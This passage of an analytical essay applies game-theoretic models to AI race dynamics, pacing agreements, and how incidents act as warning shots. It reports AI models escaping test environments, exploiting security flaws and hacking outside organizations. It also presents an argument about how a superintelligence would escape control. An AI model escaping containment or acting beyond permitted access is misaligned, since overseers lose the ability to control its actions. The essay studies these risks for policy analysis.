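- When the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a hazard, meaning a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Below or exactly at the threshold there is none.
- Each firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed, minus β times its rival's speed, with α larger than β.

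Pacing here means advancing at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and nothing threatens them. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but each year brings a hazard λ of losing everything. When the hazard is constant, joint pacing is therefore better than joint racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

With α − β at 0.10 and g at 0.5, profits grow by about 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent under pacing, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, joint pacing is worth 10 times current annual profits. Joint racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profits if the hazard is 2 percent a year, and 7.7 times if it is 8 percent.

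Comparing these two values is enough to tell whether pacing can last. In a one-shot game, a developer must also resist the temptation payoff T, the reward for racing while its rival holds back. Here the rival sees an acceleration at once and can match it, so a firm that breaks away gets little more than it would from mutual racing. Mutual restraint therefore has to be better than mutual racing (R > P), as it is in every Prisoner's Dilemma, but not better than T. If mutual racing is better, no threat can hold the firms back, because each can secure at least the value of mutual racing by racing.

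There is a second boundary, at (1 − g)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the three regions are:

- Below a hazard of 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between 5 and 15 percent, both are equilibria.
- Above 15 percent, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not.

The middle region resembles a Stag Hunt. Both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is about 1.5 percent, so a modest change in what the leader expects its rival to do could reverse its choice.

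In the RAND one-shot model, mutual racing is an equilibrium however large the danger, because a country cannot make itself safer by holding back while its rival races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm. If that firm slows to the speed of safety research, the hazard disappears for as long as it stays ahead, even if its rival continues at full speed. Slowing from 1 to g lowers the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, or 15 percentage points a year in the example. If the hazard is above 15 percent, the leader gains by slowing down, even without a promise from its rival.

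This requires one firm to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing the lead. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other moves ahead and the danger continues. In a version of the model where the firms start level and see each other's progress only after a delay, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms racing can be an equilibrium however great the hazard. Great danger therefore slows a race more reliably when there is a clear leader than when the race is close. In late 2026, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on one independent index.

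The pacing equilibrium also asks a lot of a leader. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it, so the two end up level. An executive who supports a slowdown only if the company keeps its lead is asking for something else. (In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard also holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.)

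Finally, the firms must not already be too far above the threshold. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, and the firms forgo growth while they wait. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two equal firms would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years at a hazard of 8 percent, and almost four years at 12 percent. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would keep racing.

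Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. They convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive, and the same two boundaries then apply. With a rising hazard, patience begins to matter, because firms that care more about the distant future give more weight to the larger risks late in a race.

### How soon a rival would notice

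At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The results above leave out much of that difficulty because they apply to firms that can always see each other's capabilities. In practice, developers often have stronger models in-house than those they have released.

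Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. A firm can now break an agreement in secret. If it races for the length of the lag, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. This restores the temptation payoff T, which grows with the lag.

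The formulas give the longest lag at which firms can sustain joint pacing. In both columns below, g is 0.5, the discount rate is 15 percent and α − β is 0.10, so pacing without a lag requires a hazard of at least 5 percent. The columns differ in how much a lead is worth. Being a year ahead at full speed raises a firm's profits by about a third in the first column and triples them in the second.

| Hazard per year | α = 0.30, β = 0.20 | α = 1.10, β = 1.00 |
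|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 months | 2 months |
| 8% | 3.1 years | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 5.8 years | 10 months |

In the first column, secrecy would hardly matter, since few developers would keep a model hidden for three years. In the second, the ordinary delay of some months between finishing a model and releasing it could undo an agreement. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue quickly, which suggests that the second column is closer to the truth, but these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has estimated α and β for AI developers.

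When the hazard is higher, pacing can survive a longer lag before the rival responds. If the hazard exceeds the second boundary, (1 − g)α, pacing survives any lag, because a developer would not benefit from racing even if its rival never responded. That boundary is 15 percent a year in the first column and 55 percent in the second.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model learn only how close the race is, which makes a leader more careful if it is far ahead and less careful if a rival is close behind. Developers with an agreement to pace also learn whether the others are keeping to it. Disclosing a developer's pace but not its exact lead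 might give most of the benefit with less of the harm, although pace and lead are hard to separate.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), shows that faster detection can also backfire. In its model, firms can stop racing but cannot restart, and each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one extreme example, a race leads to disaster after about a year on average. If each firm were certain that its rival was rational, racing forever would be an equilibrium in this example only if the average detection delay exceeded 15 years.

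Doubt about the rival changes this. Suppose that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational (with a disaster so close, even this much trust can be enough). The result then depends on the average delay:

- If it is longer than about 2.3 years, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same day.
- If it is between about 2.3 years and 7 months, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
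- If it is shorter than about 7 months, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise go on racing, because a rational rival will see this and follow soon.

The middle case arises because a firm loses little by waiting when news of its rival arrives quickly. Each firm would rather continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. A firm loses more by waiting when news is slow, and it can safely stop first when news is very quick. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than none when trust is low, though only if developers cannot reverse a stop. Most real pauses are reversible, and *Racing to Ruin* leaves that case to later work.

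### Where the assumptions matter

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race that no firm can win outright. Profits grow smoothly, and a small lead brings a small advantage for as long as the firms survive. If the first developer to automate AI research could pull ahead permanently, it might gain from breaking an agreement even if its rival noticed at once, because the rival could no longer match its speed. The RAND model includes such a prize but no gradual choice of speed, so neither model covers the case that worries developers most, in which a short, visible sprint decides the race.

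Modeling only two firms probably makes pacing look easier than it is. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. With delays, a firm has to watch all its rivals, and the delay that matters is how long it takes to notice that the most secretive one has stopped. With more firms, each also takes less responsibility for the hazard its speed creates, since in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) each developer counts only its own share of that hazard.

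The assumption that firms care only about profits has the opposite effect. In the model, a disaster costs firms only their future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about everyone else's losses. Executives who fear for their own lives, or for other people's, should be willing to pace at a hazard below 5 percent.

Developers would still have to agree on how large the hazard is. In the model, both firms know this, and both know exactly where the safety threshold lies. With the boundary at 5 percent a year, a developer that believes racing carries a hazard of 3 percent prefers a joint race and can start one, even if its rival believes the hazard is 8 percent. Developers have no accepted way to settle such disagreements.

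The model's assumption that a pause does not slow safety research is more doubtful, because researchers may need new and more capable models to study. If this lowered g from 0.5 to 0.2, the hazard needed for pacing would rise from 5 to 8 percent. Developers can also raise g by spending more on safety, and at g = 0.8 a hazard of 2 percent is enough. Safety spending therefore reduces the danger directly and also leaves everyone with less to lose by holding back.

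Safety might also never catch up, and *Racing to Ruin* sketches a case in which a dangerous technology leaves a permanent background risk even after every firm has stopped. Stopping then prevents only the further increase in risk, so a firm stops only if continuing would raise the risk fast enough. Firms in greater danger race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. With α at 0.30 and a discount rate of 15 percent, a firm that already faces a hazard of 5 percent a year stops if another year of racing would add at least 6 percentage points. If the hazard is already 25 percent, another year would have to add at least 12 percentage points.

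## What an incident can change in the game

In the models so far, the danger, the prize and the players' trust in each other are fixed. A serious incident can change all three at once, and some of the changes work against each other. The RAND example shows how this can happen if we take its two players to be developers. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, a cautious developer has a 30 percent chance of beating a racing one, and the shared danger c is 10. With these values, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does.

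### From the incident to the payoffs

The table gives the payoffs of the developer that had the incident. Each row after the first makes one change to the starting position.

| | T | R | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Race |
| The shared danger rises to 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Do as the rival does |
| It loses 7, whatever it does next | 59 | 53 | 43 | 27 | Race |
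| It expects to lose 7 if it races | 59 | 60 | 43 | 34 | Do as the rival does |
| It falls behind during a pause | 62 | 48 | 38 | 30 | Race |
| A government fines it 20 for racing | 46 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Hold back |

A higher c lowers T, P and S and leaves R unchanged, so once c passes 16, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. But two developers that were racing before the incident will keep racing unless each expects the other to stop. At c = 25, each must think the other is at least 64 percent likely to stop (the trust threshold). A developer that put the chance at 50 percent would keep racing until c passed 32.

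The incident also has to count against haste in particular. If it convinces developers that even carefully built AI carries the extra danger, R falls as far as the other payoffs and racing is still better by 6. (Developers might then prefer not to build the AI at all, but the model has no such option.)

How far an incident raises c depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose c = 10 stands for a 4 percent chance of a harm of 250. For c to reach 25, the incident must raise that chance to 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the incident would have to be about 2.7 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone who thought the incident equally likely in either case would not change their estimate.

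An incident can also cause a private loss, which harms only the affected developer. Customers it has already lost are gone whether or not it races, so losing them doesn't change its choice. But a loss it expects only if it races, for instance because customers would not forgive a second accident, discourages racing more than a shared danger of the same size. The private loss counts against racing whatever the rival does, while the shared danger counts only when the rival holds back, because a racing rival creates that danger anyway. In the example, an expected private loss above 6 makes the developer willing to match a cautious rival, and one above 16 makes it hold back whatever the rival does, which no increase in c could do.

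The rival, however, does not face this loss. If the incident frightens only one developer into holding back, the other gets 66 by racing and the first gets 34. A private loss can also make restraint more expensive, because a developer that has lost revenue and still has computing bills to pay may need its next product sooner. Estimating how much business companies lose to their rivals after an accident requires evidence from other industries.

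If the affected developer pauses to investigate, it may fall behind. Suppose it now comes first only 35 percent of the time when both move at the same pace, but 65 percent of the time if it races against a cautious rival. Racing then gains it 24, up from 16, so it would match a rival's restraint only if c exceeded 24. For the new leader, racing against a cautious rival would raise the chance of coming first only from 65 to 75 percent, which is worth 8. At c = 10, the leader would therefore hold back if the other developer did, but it can't expect that, because the developer that fell behind wants to catch up.

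Accidents may also make rushing less rewarding for everyone. Abraham and colleagues note as a limitation of their model that a faster pace could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development. If a backlash cut the value of coming first from 100 to below 70, or raised a cautious developer's chance of winning from 30 percent to above 37.5 percent, a danger of 10 would be enough to make the race a Stag Hunt.

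Trust does not appear in the table because it doesn't change the payoffs. It affects how likely each developer thinks the other is to hold back, and an incident can reduce it while making developers more worried. Suppose an incident raises c to 25. A developer that is still 70 percent sure its rival will honor an agreement should hold back. If the incident also lowers that confidence to 55 percent, the developer should race, even though it is more worried than before.

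Carelessness and secrecy both have this effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A competitor could conclude that OpenAI might break an agreement without noticing. A developer can repair some of the damage by publishing its own failures, which gives rivals some reason to believe it about other things.

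Governments can change the payoffs most directly. A penalty for racing works like a private loss that depends on racing, and if it applies to every developer, no unpenalized rival can exploit those that hold back. A fine of 20 makes restraint the best choice for all of them. Investigating or fining only the company that had the incident doesn't change its rivals' payoffs, and responding with money for a national AI program makes racing more attractive.

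### Tan's argument that the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan wrote in 2025 and revised in May 2026, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about incidents. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment I. With probability π the AI works as intended and the first player wins a prize V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

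- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the player that does not

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better when πV exceeds I. With a success probability π of 0.8 and an investment I of 10, a player deploys if the prize V exceeds 12.5.

If D is 100, the expected loss from disaster is 20, and deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range of prizes between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. With a prize of 25, for example, a player that deploys expects to lose 10, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival deployed first.

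If an incident convinces both players that a disaster would be twice as bad as they had thought, D rises to 200. Deployment is then worthwhile only for prizes above 62.5, but the players still deploy at 12.5. The incident does not delay them at all, and it doubles the range of prizes for which they knowingly do something harmful.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike avoids nuclear war, at least for the time being. The worse that war would be, the more the country must stand to gain from a first strike for it to be worth attempting. In Tan's race, a player that waits still suffers the disaster, because another player causes it.

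Alarm can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 75 percent. By deploying first, it lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 when D is 100. It therefore deploys once the prize exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5. If D doubles, the threshold drops to zero, and the developer would deploy an AI with no commercial value just to stop its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified their companies' part in the race.

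An incident at a rival's company can have the same effect without any change in D, because it lowers the estimate of the rival's competence. If that estimate falls from 75 to 70 percent, the figure is again zero. But the premium depends on a developer rating itself above its rival, and an incident of its own can weaken that belief. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken out and hacked outside organizations. A developer that has had to admit this should find it harder to believe that the world is safer if it wins the race.

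Tan's formula also allows for a kind of warning that he does not discuss. An incident may teach developers more about how likely their AI is to fail than about how bad a disaster would be. If both players' estimated chance of success falls from 80 to 50 percent, each deploys only once the prize exceeds 20, up from 12.5. The greater risk of disaster still cancels out, so a player waits only because an AI that is less likely to work is a worse investment. That is an ordinary commercial reason for caution, and a fairly weak one when the prize is enormous.

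Tan points out that the race between America and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning about extinction. That fits the model, but the prize was also growing, which would have drawn more effort even without the warnings. He also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who describe another way fear can backfire. People who think extinction is likely care less about the distant future, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it.

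### Where the two models part

Danger also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival races, since the gap between P and S is 16 at every level of danger. Tan makes the same comparison, between coming first and coming second in a race that somebody is certain to run. But the RAND model also allows for a rival that holds back. In that case a developer compares T with R, and R contains no danger because nobody is rushing. Tan draws a similar distinction when he says that Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race begins, while he models a race under way, in which a player takes the rival's acceleration for granted.

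One formula covers both results. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if a player waits, and suppose that nothing happens if neither deploys. With Tan's numbers, a player who waits loses 20r on average instead of 20, so a player deploys once the prize exceeds (30 − 20r)/0.8. The table gives the result for both sizes of disaster.

| Chance that the rival deploys | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
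| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The danger cancels out only in the first row. If a player thinks its rival might hold back, a worse disaster means it needs a larger prize before it will race, and this effect grows with the chance that the rival holds back. Root likewise concludes that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation once they build up.

In discussing monitoring, Tan accepts that if a leader can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it no longer fears coming second and can give full weight to the harm a disaster would do. Near the end of the race, monitoring becomes dangerous, because a developer that is behind may learn that its rival is about to deploy and rush out an unsafe system of its own, which Tan calls a breakout.

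His other main assumption, that the loser gets nothing, fits companies less well than states. If the second developer still ends up with a quarter of the market, players start deploying at 25 instead of 12.5. D still doesn't affect that decision when the rival is certain to deploy. With D at 100, deployment is then worthwhile only above 50, so the suicide region moves up but stays the same width.

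Tan is right that a developer convinced its rivals will carry on after an incident has no reason to slow down, however frightened it is. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not change the race unless it leads to new rules, such as liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system. This conclusion underrates incidents, because Abraham and colleagues are right that an incident can change what developers expect of one another as well as make them more afraid.

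### Why a public event counts for more

Two developers may learn the same alarming fact in private and both keep racing because neither knows how the other will interpret it. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues write that countries need common knowledge of the risks before cooperation can work, and their payoffs help explain why ordinary knowledge is not enough.

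Suppose c is either 10 or 25, and developers A and B consider the two equally likely. An evaluator discovers that c is 25 and tells only A. A passes the news to B through a channel that loses one message in ten. B automatically confirms, A confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost.

If B hears nothing, it assumes that c is probably 10 and races. If A sends the news and gets no reply, either its message was lost (a 10 percent chance) or B's reply was (9 percent). A therefore thinks it 53 percent likely that B never heard the news and is racing. At c = 25, A needs to be 64 percent sure that B will hold back to hold back itself, so A races too.

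Next, suppose that B did get the news and replied, but has heard nothing since. By the same arithmetic, B thinks it 53 percent likely that its reply never arrived. An A without a reply races, as we have just seen, so B also races. The argument repeats itself after any number of confirmations. Both developers may know that the danger is high, and know that the other knows, and still race. (This is a version of a puzzle that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989 as the electronic mail game.)

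If the evaluator had published the finding instead, each developer would have known that the other had seen it, and that the other knew this as well. The chain of doubts would never have started. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium, alongside mutual racing. Real executives presumably don't follow such a chain beyond a few steps, and a frank telephone call may help more in practice than in theory. But the worry is realistic. A developer that slows down because of something it learned privately has to wonder whether its competitors learned it too, took it seriously, and expect others to act on it.

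A spectacular public incident removes much of this doubt in a day, even if the people who matter already know the facts. In late August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident. The attack was more than a month old and OpenAI had disclosed it in July, but the newsletter Platformer described alarmed messages spreading on social media within hours of the report's publication. People were reacting partly to details that had not been public before. The report also gave everyone in the field their first chance to read the same full account and see everyone else reading it.

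After a public incident, developers know that their rivals have heard the news, but not whether those rivals are alarmed. Public statements by the rivals' staff can help show this. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with names attached one week after OpenAI's disclosure, so each company could see how many people at the others shared its worries.

Developers also need a shared idea of how to respond. An incident in a cybersecurity test suggests an obvious remedy, isolating such tests better, which everyone can adopt without slowing the race. Delaying training runs is less directly related to the incident and harder to agree on without discussion.

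Publicity can just as well lead developers to coordinate on racing. If the most visible fact after an incident is that one large developer intends to carry on, the others will expect one another to race, and each will have good reason to race too.

An incident's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it becomes public, and in 2026 companies largely decided that themselves. AEI, an American think tank, noted that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the Hugging Face incident. A developer that expects to lose many customers has a motive to keep an incident quiet, and its silence can prevent the common knowledge that collective restraint requires.

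### What turns an incident into a warning shot

A warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Whether an incident qualifies therefore depends on how people respond to it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include pacing capabilities when needed.

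*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, asks why this incident drew so much attention when similar ones had not. Its examples of neglected warnings are fairly striking:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
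- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.

The post's explanation is that the Hugging Face incident made a good story and that the companies said it mattered. Anthropic had put the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican case came from small security firms. The incident at OpenAI was also more serious in one way, by the post's own account, because the model had found and used a previously unknown security flaw. A handful of cases can't show how much of the difference came from presentation. If much of it did, developers have considerable influence over whether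 their accidents become warnings.

Presentation is only one of several things that have to go right. For an event to slow AI development:

- It has to come early enough for a response to make a difference.
- People outside the field have to feel its effects or at least picture them easily.
- It has to happen at a definite moment, since people get used to slow changes.
- It has to surprise them, or they will have no reason to change their minds.
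- They have to be able to trace it to AI.
- They have to conclude that AI development should slow down, and not that they need more AI for protection.
- Somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

Few imaginable disasters meet all of these conditions. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish that AI had been involved. People would notice an attack that cut off a city's water, and investigators could probably find traces of AI in it. But after years of warnings about hackers, it would surprise few people, and the natural response would be to buy better defenses. The Hugging Face incident was sudden and clearly the work of AI, but hardly anyone outside the industry felt its effects.

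Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt the development of superintelligence, think people should not wait for a major incident. One of their arguments, in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book on superintelligence, is that a superintelligence that wanted to escape human control would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily blame the disaster on that AI's weaknesses or on its users.

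They also doubt that developers can learn much from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and redesign the craft. When an AI misbehaves, its developer cannot trace the fault in the same way, and retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare. If developers believe they have fixed the problem, their estimate of c falls again and they return to the race they were in before, whether or not the underlying danger has changed.

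Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in the same text that a slightly more determined escape attempt would not be news, but one in July 2026 was. By August 3, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee had called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* Though too pessimistic about attention, the prediction may still be right about restraint, because neither a briefing nor a demand to preserve records slows developers down.

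### Reading the warning as a reason to go faster

People can use the same incident to argue for restraint or for faster development. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a terrorist who creates a biological weapon with the help of AI. Developers might say that the real danger is bad people using AI, and that they must hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, developers might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the next one should be smarter.

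An incident that frightens people about AI in general can still increase demand for it, and something like this happened in 2026. Platformer reported that Hugging Face had turned to Chinese models to defend itself because the US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cybersecurity abilities of their best models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to build and share open AI tools for security. Platformer considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models, but defenders do need capable tools.

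In the RAND model, an incident that increases demand for defensive AI raises both the danger and the value of coming first. Suppose it raises the danger, c, from 10 to 25, which on its own would make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but also raises the value of coming first from 100 to 150. The first-mover gain is then 26, slightly more than the danger, so racing is dominant again even though developers are more worried than before.

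### The case that warnings help

An incident can still be useful as a warning. Governments rarely regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts. They find it much easier to act after a failure has happened, because they no longer have to persuade people that it is possible, which is the hardest part of the argument.

Governments have also responded quickly to some past shocks. Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in the spring of 1986, and within five months governments had adopted two treaties, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance afterward. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible in 1987. Both cases had a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, and an international body ready to organize talks. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl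 but produced only a voluntary plan. No AI body has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986, so Chernobyl gives some hope that an AI incident could lead to an agreement, but less hope that it would do so as quickly.

Skeptics usually cite COVID. Soares was similarly pessimistic about governments in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even the possibility that a laboratory leak had killed millions of people did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few scientists do this research and a ban would have cost little. The example is troubling because the race to build AI involves far more money. But as a reader replied to Soares, one failure does not prove that governments are hopeless, because they have acted strongly against other threats. COVID also differs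 from the Hugging Face break-in because its origin was disputed, while nobody disputes whose models broke in.

Preparation probably matters more than the size of the shock. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so. They suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in several governments had the proposal ready. The Iraq war is an odd model for good policy, but it does show that a response can go far beyond what the event seems to justify.

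An early incident can also lead to restraint with much less alarm than a late one. In the repeated version of the RAND game, with the same incomes from ordinary AI as before, the danger needed to sustain restraint rises with the chance that AGI arrives in each round. If the chance is 20 percent, a c of about 3 is enough. At 50 percent c must be 9.5, and at 80 percent about 13.6, because the sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the less a developer that breaks an agreement has to fear from its rival's later response. However, early incidents involve weaker systems, so people find them easier to dismiss, and they are less convincing evidence of what an advanced AI can do.

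## Whether one firm's accident hurts its rivals or helps them

An accident at one company also changes what its rivals earn. Customers may switch to its competitors, which economists call the competitive effect, or they may lose confidence in the whole industry, which is the contagion effect. The two usually occur together, and a rival gains or loses depending on which is larger.

If an AI developer's accident helps its rivals, the accident punishes that developer and rewards the others for carrying on. If the accident hurts every developer, each has a stake in how careful the others are. But that stake does not give a developer a reason to be careful itself, and a model of the AI race shows how much this matters.

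### The chance of exposure

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers competing over many rounds for a market worth b per round. A developer that restrains itself pays c for safety precautions. One that races skips them and works s times as fast, and the two divide the market in proportion to their speeds. In each round, a racing developer also has a probability f of being exposed. Exposure has a purely competitive effect, because the exposed developer loses its customers for that round and its rival gets the whole market, unless the rival is exposed too.

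The four payoffs in a round are:

- T (race while the rival holds back): (1 − f) × sb/(s + 1)
- R (both hold back): b/2 − c
- P (both race): (1 − f²) × b/2
- S (hold back while the rival races): (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) + fb − c

Han and colleagues set b to 4, c to 1 and s to 1.5. If nobody finds out, a developer earns 2.4 by racing against a restrained rival and 1 by holding back too. Holding back does at least as well only if the chance of exposure, f, reduces the expected 2.4 to 1 or less, so f must be at least 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58 percent.

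Against a racing rival, an accident risk of about 43 percent is enough to make care the better choice, because a careful developer takes the market if the rival has an accident. The careful developer earns 3 in a round when that happens and 0.6 when it does not. Between 43 and 58 percent, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a careful developer and a careless one can coexist indefinitely.

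The model also includes disasters, in which a racing developer loses everything it has earned. In a long race with a 30 percent risk of disaster, the two thresholds fall to about 40 and 29 percent. Lasting punishment also helps. Han and colleagues found that if customers never came back to an exposed developer, the effect in a long race would be the same as if exposure were certain.

Exposure hardly matters to a developer that expects the race to end soon. Han and colleagues add a prize of 10,000 for finishing first. If the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, the prize is worth 150 per round to a lone racer, while exposure in every round would reduce its earnings by only 2.4 per round. By their formulas, racing then spreads among developers who imitate the most successful unless the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, although all of them would do better with precautions once the risk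 passes 33 percent. With five developers instead of two, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent. In the model, however, an exposed developer can still win the prize, whereas a regulator that shut it down would take the prize away too.

### If the whole market suffers

Suppose instead that customers blame the technology, so neither developer sells anything in any round where either is exposed. Han and colleagues do not model this, but their numbers are enough to work out the payoffs.

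| | No exposure | 50%, rival gains | 50%, both lose | 70%, rival gains | 70%, both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: race against a restrained rival | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| R: both restrain themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P: both race | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| S: hold back against a racing rival | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.28 | −0.52 |

At 50 percent, contagion produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. The developers would earn twice as much if both showed restraint as they would if both raced, but each still gains by racing. If an accident at one developer helps its rival instead, neither wants mutual restraint, because precautions cost money and exposure only moves customers from one developer to the other.

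At 70 percent, the competitive effect, in which one firm's accident helps its rivals, makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Under contagion, in which the accident hurts rivals too, the game is a Stag Hunt, and restraint is the best choice only if a developer is at least about 71 percent sure that its rival will also hold back. This is because a careful developer can still lose customers over a rival's accident, in which case its precautions gain it nothing.

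So contagion gives developers a reason to want a common rule. The competitive effect can make each of them careful without one if exposure is likely enough. When exposure is unlikely, it can reward a developer that was no more careful than its rival. If both race and one is exposed, the other gets a market of 4 instead of 2.

Most accidents fall somewhere between these extremes. If the chance of exposure is 70 percent, a developer facing a racing rival does better by holding back as long as it keeps at least 36 percent of the market after the rival is exposed. That is slightly less than the 40 percent it had before, so it doesn't need to gain from the accident. It only needs customers to be able to tell it apart from the developer that caused the accident.

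Han and colleagues tried a related change, in which a disaster at a risk-taking developer also destroys part of its careful rival's earnings. Risk-taking became more common in long races and hardly changed in short ones. They consider the increase an improvement where disasters are unlikely, but their measure of social welfare includes only the developers' earnings.

### Bankruptcies and air crashes

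Economists usually measure the two effects with an event study. They estimate how much a company's share price would have moved anyway in the days around an announcement and attribute the rest of the change to the news. The result reflects what investors expect a rival to earn, but it doesn't show whether the rival became more careful.

Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankruptcy lowered the value of the firm's competitors by 1 percent on average. The loss was larger in heavily indebted industries and in those where share prices normally moved together. Competitors gained in industries with few firms and little debt, presumably because they could take over the bankrupt firm's customers and had enough money to outlast any period of doubt.

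Cheng and McDonald found in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* that airlines gained when another airline went bankrupt, while railroads lost when another railroad did. They attribute the difference to market structure. Ease of switching may be part of the reason, since a traveler can book with another airline in minutes, but a factory beside one company's tracks may have no other railroad to use.

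Lenders also charge companies more for loans in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, though the increase is again smaller in concentrated industries.

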